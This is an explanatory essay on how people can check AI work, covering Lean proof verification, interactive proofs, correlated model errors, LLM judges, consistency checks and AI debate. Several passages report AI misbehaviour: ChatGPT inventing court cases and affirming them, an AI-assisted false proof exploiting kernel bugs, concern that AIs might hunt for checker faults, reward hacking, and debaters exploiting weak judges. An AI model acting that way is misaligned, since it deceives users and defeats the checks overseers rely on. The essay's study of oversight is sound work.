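A mathematical proof is a certificate for a theorem, but ordinary proofs skip steps that only a specialist can fill in. Lean is a language for writing proofs in which a computer can check every step. Someone writes the statement of the theorem in Lean, and then a person or an AI writes a proof, of any length and by any method. Lean expands the proof into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each one. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), calls even the component that prepares these steps "untrusted by design". If the kernel works properly, no mistake or trick elsewhere can make it accept a false theorem.

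On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line. It has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months.

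The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the hypothesis was stated correctly in Mathlib (Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems), that the proof files compiled without errors, that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement, and that several proof checkers accepted the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the files and obtained the same raw proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy that could not run malicious code hidden in the original.

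In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, Lean's kernel accepted them, and a second, independently written kernel accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of only about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein checked that version in five hours, and six kernels accepted it.

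Rubinstein ran the first check of Anthropic's proof with Claude Code, a programming tool built on Anthropic's models. If his report were the only evidence, readers would in effect be relying on an Anthropic model to verify the company's own proof. But he published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the check, and Andrew Sutherland at MIT and others ran their own checks.

None of this explains why the hypothesis is true, so mathematicians knew that it was true before they understood the reason. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written for human readers, is 265 pages long and still rests on thirteen assumptions that it does not prove outright.

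### What the kernel cannot check

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they intended. The Xena mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right to a casual reader but is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

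Nobody could have proved that version, so someone would soon have noticed the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because a system can prove it and appear to have solved the original problem. This was less of a risk with the Riemann hypothesis, because the project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already written the formal statement, so no one could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's proof.

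For other theorems, the statement alone is very long. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to Xena, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most complicated of them carefully. He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. It is reasonable evidence against a careless slip, which would usually make the theorem false and unprovable, but weaker evidence against a definition that leaves out a difficult case.

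Someone must also check the axioms, the assumptions a Lean proof may use without proving them. An author can add new ones, or fill a gap with the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean provisionally accept a claim without proof. This check is easy because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Rubinstein found that the Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for it in Lean. The written proof factorised the expression wrongly, but the chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the right factors. Lean therefore verified the theorem without checking the written proof.

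Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five. The researchers do not claim that the paper is wrong. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's estimate, but not to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

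### When the checker is wrong

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because it lacked a check when handling certain definitions. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of his report.

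The false proof had also passed a version of nanoda, the independent checker that Rubinstein later used. As de Moura explains, nanoda did make the check that the kernel lacked. But that version was a week old and had a different bug, which the developers had since fixed. The false proof exploited both bugs by putting an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the one place that the kernel did not check. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

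Lawrence Paulson, a veteran developer of proof software, doubted that second checkers were worthwhile. He wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on his blog Machine Logic, that he knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared them to a spare car towed on a trailer that turns out to be broken too. He preferred a smaller kernel with fewer places for bugs. Two days later de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them. Second checkers do therefore catch errors, although these examples came from a deliberate search for bugs and not from a false theorem that anyone had believed.

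A second checker helps only if it does not share the first one's mistakes. Lean4lean, another checker, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design. By October, Lean came with four additional checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. A compiler could still introduce a bug when turning con-leche into a working program, so Joachim Breitner, who led the project, also produced a version in another programming language, Rust.

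Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. A month later the community used con-leche to check a Riemann proof that Claude had found. Using Claude's checker on Claude's proof raises a concern similar to self-verification. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) warns that a checker able to verify itself might contain an error that makes it wrongly declare itself correct. But the Riemann result doesn't depend on con-leche alone, because nanoda and several other checkers also accepted the proof without relying on it. For the result to be wrong, all of the checkers would need different bugs that let the error through.

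Bugs outside the kernel's logic can mislead people as well. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a fault in how Lean splits text to make Lean display a tiny "proof" of the theorem as checked. Some people worry that an AI under pressure to deliver a proof might search for such faults by itself. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, wrote in December that he had not yet seen an agent do this without being told to. Running several up-to-date checkers is still an easy precaution.

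### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or partial progress on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of "many of the proofs", and according to Xena, around 45% of the papers have some Lean code. OpenAI's notes on the collection, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warned that some results without Lean code "could have issues".

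Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one of the three and a construction on which the other two depended. None of the three had Lean code. A sign error is easy to miss in a long calculation, but Lean's kernel, which checks each step of a formal proof, would have rejected it.

Lean code did not guarantee that a paper's main result was right. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which algebraists had been trying to settle since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results, but noted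 on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, nobody had checked this systematically, though Xena saw no reason to expect the checks to fail.

The withdrawal rate of three in 722, under half a percent, may understate the error rate. A mistake in a paper without a complete Lean proof comes to light only when someone competent reads it closely, and the release was far too large for that to happen quickly. Leech and colleagues also count 14 other papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. Someone who wants to rely on one of these results should first ask a mathematician who reads Lean to compare the formal theorem with the one in the paper.

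### Questioning a stronger prover

In an interactive proof, the verifier can ask questions, so the prover doesn't have to anticipate every doubt as she would in a written certificate. This allows a weak verifier to check claims by a much stronger prover. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks her whether he did. If the colours differ, she can answer correctly every time. If the balls are identical, she has to guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million.

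He gets this evidence without seeing the colours or trusting his friend, but he must hide the coin from her. He has also learned only that she can tell the balls apart. If one ball has a scratch that he hasn't noticed, she could pass the test even if both were green. As with the Lean version of Fermat's theorem, a perfect check may still not address the question he had in mind.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff worked out the theory in the 1980s. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) sets out the theory's two requirements. Completeness means an honest prover will almost always convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means no prover, whatever its strategy or computing power, has more than a tiny chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

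Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes (*State of the Art Report*, 2023). These problems include deciding who can force a win in many board games, where a written proof might have to cover an enormous number of possible replies by the opponent.

In the standard theory, the prover may need unlimited computing power, which no AI has. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) therefore proposes "doubly-efficient" proofs, in which both sides do a manageable amount of work, as an alternative to debate between AI systems. The verifier can consult an outside source of answers, which could represent human judgement, but does so far less often than someone repeating the whole computation would.

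The theory also assumes that the verifier carries out every check perfectly, which people don't. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that earlier guarantees for a person questioning a language model assumed an idealised verifier. The person must confirm valid replies and spot errors before getting tired, which is hard for a novice. Replacing the person with another language model doesn't solve the problem. *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that checking one step at a time is much easier than judging a whole answer, but that a model working near the limit of its ability may reject sound steps or miss flawed ones.

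### Models that prove their own answers

In 2024 Noga Amit and colleagues proposed training a model to prove to a verifier that its answers are correct. One of their examples was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose the numbers are 391 and 299, and the model answers 23. As proof, it can supply the equation 4 × 299 − 3 × 391 = 23. The verifier divides both numbers by 23 and finds no remainder, so 23 is a common divisor. Any other common divisor must also divide 4 × 299 − 3 × 391, which is 23, so none can be larger.

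The guarantee applies to each answer separately, so users don't need to know how often the model is right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explains that soundness must hold against every possible prover, while the model's success in convincing the verifier is averaged over typical questions. If training goes badly, the model will often fail to prove its answers, and users will know not to rely on them.

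The verifier is hard to build. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that Amit and colleagues, like others before them, relied on hand-designed verifiers. People can write a verifier for common divisors, but nobody knows how to write one that checks a diagnosis of muscle strain. Other researchers train the verifier as well as the prover, in what they call prover-verifier games. This extends the method to ordinary questions, but a trained verifier can be fooled, and only experiments can show how often.

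Training a model to give checkable answers can make it less accurate, an effect researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and a second to write a checkable argument for the same answer. The paper also distinguishes being checkable from being correct, since a model might give good proofs for the problems it gets right and still answer others wrongly. A related proposal, *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), would let a model's owner prove statistical claims about the model rather than the correctness of individual answers.

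### Tests and citations

Programmers usually check AI-written code by running it on examples. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) groups such tests with clinical trials rather than formal proof, because they are practical but incomplete. For example, a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year will pass a test on every year from 1901 to 2099 but fail on 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

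Random testing can put an upper bound on how often a program fails. A program that gives a wrong result for one input in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 100 random tests. Being 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and the test inputs must resemble the ones that users will supply. Tests written by the same AI are weaker evidence, since a model that gets the leap-year rule wrong will probably write a test with the wrong answer for 2100. A person's own quick tests can also miss errors, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

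A citation can let readers check a factual claim without trusting the AI system that made it, but it provides little assurance until someone opens the source. In 2023, two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. A search of a legal database would have shown within minutes that the decisions didn't exist.

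Even a genuine source may not support the claim. A user who confirms that a cited medical guideline exists still has to read the relevant passage and see whether it applies to a swollen calf after a long flight. If it does, he no longer needs the chatbot to tell him what the guideline recommends, but he still has to trust the doctors who wrote it. That is usually an improvement, because they put their names to it and other doctors could criticise it.

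### Is checking easier than producing?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that checking work is much easier than producing it in most fields, including research. If he is right, people could safely get a lot of help from AI systems that know more than they do. John Wentworth disputed Christiano's claim as a general rule.

In computer science, checking an answer is sometimes harder than producing it. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. Translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean raises the same difficulty. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in such prose is, in general, even harder than deciding whether programs stop. These results concern the worst case, however. Requiring programmers to supply a proof that their program stops can make checking easy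 again, though it gives them more work.

Wentworth's everyday example was the single-hose portable air conditioner. It blows air from the room out of the window, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. Buyers feel a cold draught and give it high ratings. Christiano thought the design lost less efficiency than Wentworth supposed. The example still shows how people can check the wrong thing, because the buyers tested the air at the vent when they wanted to know about the room. A man whose calf feels better after a day's rest might likewise conclude that the chatbot was right to call it a strain, although pain from a clot can also vary from day to day.

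Christiano's claim is most convincing when the person asking can state exactly what would count as a right answer and can refuse any answer that comes without a certificate. This is often possible in mathematics and in many programming tasks. The claim is much less convincing for research plans and business strategies, where deciding what to check may take as much expertise as producing the plan. Nobody can attach a certificate to a forecast of next year's unemployment rate, so anyone who has to act on the forecast before the rate is known needs another kind of evidence.

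## Does agreement between AI systems count as confirmation?

People who cannot check an answer often ask a second AI system. Companies do this on a large scale, using one model to grade another's work or monitor it for mistakes, because models are cheaper and faster than people. Suppose the man with the swollen calf asks another company's chatbot, and it also diagnoses a muscle strain. Whether this should reassure him depends on what the second chatbot would have said if he had a clot.

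### Goldman's guru

Goldman worked out the answer for human experts. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet a thousand of them give an outsider no more reason to believe him than he gave alone, because they would have agreed with him if he had been wrong. Suppose source X has asserted a claim and source Y then asserts it too. The evidence that Y adds is this likelihood ratio:

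P(Y agrees, given that X asserts the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X asserts the claim and it is false)

If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right (a ratio of 1), Y's agreement is no evidence that X is right. This is true of a source that always copies X, and also of one that agrees with X 40% of the time whether X is right or wrong.

A person who is 50% confident of the answer to a yes-or-no question consults two AI systems that are each right 80% of the time. The first system's answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, which raises the person's confidence in that answer to 80%. If the second system errs independently, its agreement multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. If it always copies the first system's answer, confidence stays at 80%. If it copies the first system's answer half the time and otherwise works out its own,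 it will agree with 90% of the first system's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Its agreement then multiplies the odds by 1.5, to 6 to 1, or 86%.

The relevant kind of independence is conditional independence, meaning that once you know the truth, one source's answer doesn't help you predict the other's. Two good doctors will often agree because both can recognise a clot, and that agreement is compatible with conditional independence. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume conditional independence until they learn otherwise, and so may simply count experts. Goldman disagreed, because two experts who have never influenced each other may both have learned from the same third person. He wanted some reason to think that the second expert could have avoided the first one's mistake, for instance by running a separate experiment or looking for objections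 the first had missed. He thought novices could often expect this of scientists, who criticise one another. For chatbots, the ability of one to avoid another's mistakes needs to be measured.

### How often do models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. Across 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another test, mostly with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no announced connection between the two models.

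The pattern also appears in specialised fields. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that smaller GPT and Claude models shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict. These included answers that each model gave almost every time, so repeating the question doesn't expose them as errors.

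Some of these shared mistakes may come from errors in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000, and attributes some of the agreement to flawed questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics then gives

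effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent judges. People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, and the true overlap in mistakes may be smaller. Still, in the example of the two 80% sources, a correlation of 0.39 would mean that the second source's agreement raises the man's confidence from 80% to only 87%, instead of 94%.

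Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a standard set of 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, about 2.5 times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. That multiple is uncertain because 17 is a small number, but no vote among the models could have found the right answer to those problems.

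### Where agreement works well

Agreement between different models can still be useful. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model's own most common answer was right 11 times. The answer favoured by a panel of four models from different developers was right 17 times, the most possible with those solutions. On graduate-level science questions, the panel's advantage was only 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

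The answer format probably explains much of the difference. The competition's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so models that make different mistakes rarely arrive at the same wrong number. In Liu's study, the four models never all gave the same wrong answer to a competition problem, but they did on 3% of the science questions and 14% of the questions in a ten-option general test. The man's question is more like a multiple-choice test because a swollen calf has only a few common explanations. Two chatbots that both miss the clot could easily both diagnose a strain.

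*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) explains why choosing models from different developers may do little to avoid the problem. How often two models both accept a false claim depends on their individual error rates as well as on the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 10% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept 4.2% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 3.3%, while halving both error rates instead reduces it to 2.0%.

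Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations using one kind of probe on 15 open models. They are the averages for pairs from the same family and for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (9.8%). With another kind of probe, it was slightly higher for different-family pairs (8.9%, compared with 8.4%). For a user choosing a second model, its accuracy therefore matters at least as much as who made it.

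### Why the mistakes overlap

Models from rival companies learn from much of the same public text. If thousands of web pages blame calf pain after a flight on cramped muscles, two models can learn the same mistake without either copying the other, as in Goldman's reply to Pollock. Their training methods are also similar, since developers commonly reward answers that people like, and people tend to like the same things.

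Some models also learn directly from other models' outputs. In 2023, researchers built the chatbot Vicuna by training one of Meta's models on conversations that people had had with ChatGPT. That comes close to Goldman's case of the guru and follower. AI-written text on the web can pass one model's errors to another even when no developer intends it.

How much each cause contributes is unclear. Kim and colleagues found more overlap between models that shared a developer or a basic design, but also between models that were individually more accurate. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with accuracy among 130 models, after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They compared only models from different developers, so companies reusing their own models can't explain the trend. It was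 stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions accounted for little of it. The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations, and the models they tested were much weaker than today's best.

### AI systems as judges

A second model can also grade the first one's answer instead of producing its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade answers from 39 others without using an answer key. One of the judges, Qwen2.5-72B, judged 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. After adjusting for accuracy, the researchers found all nine judges gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

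This result can occur without favouritism. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge will mark another model's wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer, and will reject correct answers that it would have missed. In their data, judges therefore overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to use current models to check more capable future ones.

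Researchers disagree about whether judges also favour their own writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models ranked their own medical answers more generously than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten judges after accounting for the quality of what they judged. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest apparent bias, but nearly every other judge also rated it highly.

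*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a fairer test that compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. But even a judge with no self-preference would approve the diagnosis of a strain if it had learned the same mistake as the model that made it.

### Looking for contradictions

A contradiction can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer, whereas agreement cannot reveal an error that both models share. Suppose a user asks a model for the probability that unemployment will be above 4.5% next December, and it answers 60%. In a new conversation, the user asks for the probability that it will be 4.5% or lower, and the model answers 55%. Exactly one of these outcomes will occur, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%, so at least one is wrong. Someone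 who paid 60 cents and 55 cents for two tickets, each worth a dollar if its outcome occurred, would lose 15 cents either way.

In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed checks of this kind for systems whose answers people cannot grade. They found a strong chess program that valued equivalent positions differently, and a model that granted a defendant bail only after they had added a crime to his record. In 2025 Paleka and colleagues followed with checks for AI forecasters, scoring each contradiction by the profit a trader could make from it. Forecasters with fewer contradictions also tended to be more accurate once the outcomes were known. The checks are therefore useful for comparing forecasters long before the events they predict, but consistency doesn't prove accuracy, since a model that answers 50% to every question always passes the check on an event and its opposite.

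Gorbett and colleagues extend the idea to two models. They ask each model separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and someone who doesn't know which number is larger can still detect it. But if both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they are both wrong, and their answers are as consistent as those of two models that know the answer. Suppose the test covers 100 pairs of claims and both models accept the false claim in 10 of them. If they also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the contradictions reveal 6 shared errors and miss the other 4.

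In the experiments, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to answer yes, contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their answers, depending on the dataset. The check is weakest for models trained to be consistent, because nearly all the errors they still share will be ones that contradictions don't expose. Developers who reward a model for passing consistency checks may therefore make the checks less informative without making the model more truthful.

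### Setting two models against each other

Debate is meant to produce useful disagreement between models that might otherwise make the same mistake. In the version Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, decides between them.

Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of 10,000 expenses, and the judge has no time to add them up. Each debater gives a subtotal for each half of the list. If one debater's total is false, at least one of that debater's subtotals must be false too, and the opponent can point to it. They then split that half in the same way. After at most 14 rounds, they disagree about a single expense, and the judge checks one receipt.

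*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the general result from 2018 that if both sides of a debate play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can correctly decide any question in PSPACE, the same large class that interactive proofs cover. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge need inspect only a small part of the transcript. These results assume that the honest debater can find the false step. In a long argument about economics or medicine, the debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong without being able to identify which step fails. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, and in 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate designed to reduce it.

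Goldman's novice could infer that the expert who answers the other's objections knows more. That inference works less well in AI debate, because the two debaters are often copies of the same model and neither knows more than the other. The judge has to hope that the true side is easier to defend. Goldman also warned that polish can pass for expertise, and this risk is greater in AI debate. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who thought a confident manner was least trustworthy where people pay highly for it. Training a debater to win over judges similarly rewards a confident manner.

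### What the experiments found

The best-known early success came from Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024. Their judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Without help, human judges were right 60% of the time and model judges 48%. After a debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But the debaters could quote passages from the story, so the judges received evidence they had lacked.

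Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate more widely that year, including on mathematics and programming problems that the judge could see in full. Debate usually beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, but it did not reliably beat a judge answering alone. Consultancy was also easy to beat, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded judges' beliefs before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The copies debated two-answer questions about little-known developments in science and technology, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic, while the model judges in this table were assigned no beliefs.

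| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were too large to put down to chance. The 16-point gain for people is encouraging but less impressive than it sounds. Guessing would score 50%, so a debate that only shook people's beliefs and left them guessing would have produced about half of the gain. Consultancy produced no gain, though people in that group started at 51.3% and so had less to correct. Combining several people's verdicts after the debate, weighted by their confidence, scored higher, at 65.3%.

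Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss a debate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 18.7% of the time and corrected a wrong one 25.8% of the time. Discussion significantly improved accuracy only in the mixed panels of seven, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Choosing different models therefore seems to matter more when they discuss a question than one would expect from Gorbett and colleagues' figures for separate verdicts.

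In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose solutions to programming and logic puzzles, a second model, the critic, say whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judge the solutions. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the proposer, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, adding the critic made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. In one of these two combinations, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16% to 31% with one.

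Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first objection rather than later rebuttals. This is evidence against judging by which side answers the other's objections, at least for puzzles like these. The critic helped by pointing to something specific that the judge could check, such as an input on which the program failed.

Human judges can be tricked too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), some debaters used arguments that exploited a known bias in human thinking. Judges who looked for inconsistencies sided with those debaters in 2 of 8 cases, while other judges did so in 119 of 188 (63%). Such arguments can therefore succeed often, but eight cases are too few to establish that looking for inconsistencies protects people.

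Developers can also use debate to train models. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which this training reduced reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without doing the intended task. In another study they cite, training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

The man could try a small version of debate by asking the second chatbot for the best reason to think the first is wrong. If it mentions a clot, he can raise that with a doctor. But telling a model to disagree may not be enough. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight AI answers to each of a set of medical questions. On the hardest test, all eight agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On an easier test, an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Across three tests,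 adding retrieved counter-evidence changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones, which still left most of the wrong answers unchanged.

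## What can a track record show?

Goldman's example of an esoteric claim that becomes exoteric is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. A novice who has an astronomer's prediction in writing can check it on the day by looking at the sky. If her predictions keep coming true, he can infer, without learning any astronomy, that she has some way of knowing these things that he lacks. Her track record is her past answers, scored against outcomes that became known later.

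Luck is a poor explanation for success when there are many possible answers. Goldman's examples are a doctor who picks the right medicine from tens of thousands and the engineers who found a series of steps that would land a spaceship on the moon. A correct diagnosis of muscle strain is weaker evidence of skill, because a chatbot that gave that diagnosis to everyone with a sore calf would be right fairly often.

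Goldman concedes that novices can seldom get an expert's track record. A juror, for example, cannot research the witnesses' past testimony. An AI system's record is easier to get, since anyone can ask a chatbot a thousand questions in an afternoon, save the answers, and wait to see which turn out to be right.

### What a sound record needs

A forecaster has to commit to an answer before anyone knows the outcome. This is especially hard to ensure with AI, because a model asked to predict last year's elections may have read the results during training or may find them on the web. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, avoids the problem by asking only about events that have not happened yet. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that this leaves no risk of contamination from training data.

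The record also has to include every answer. Suppose a tipster emails 1,024 people about a share price, telling half that it will rise and half that it will fall. He then writes only to those who got the correct prediction, and splits them the same way. After ten rounds, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row and may pay for an eleventh.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions a founder of an AI company who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. A gambler starting with $35 would make slightly more by winning sixteen fair double-or-nothing bets in a row, which about one in 65,000 would manage. Bots can bet on hundreds of markets a week, and a long run of small wins is much harder to attribute to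 luck. But to check this, an outsider would need the full list of bets and some idea of how many other founders' bots had lost everything.

Finally, a record needs a baseline, which is the score a simpler method would get on the same questions. As the blog post points out, a hit rate of 85% means nothing unless you know how hard the questions were, because correctly predicting something as certain as the sunrise doesn't show skill.

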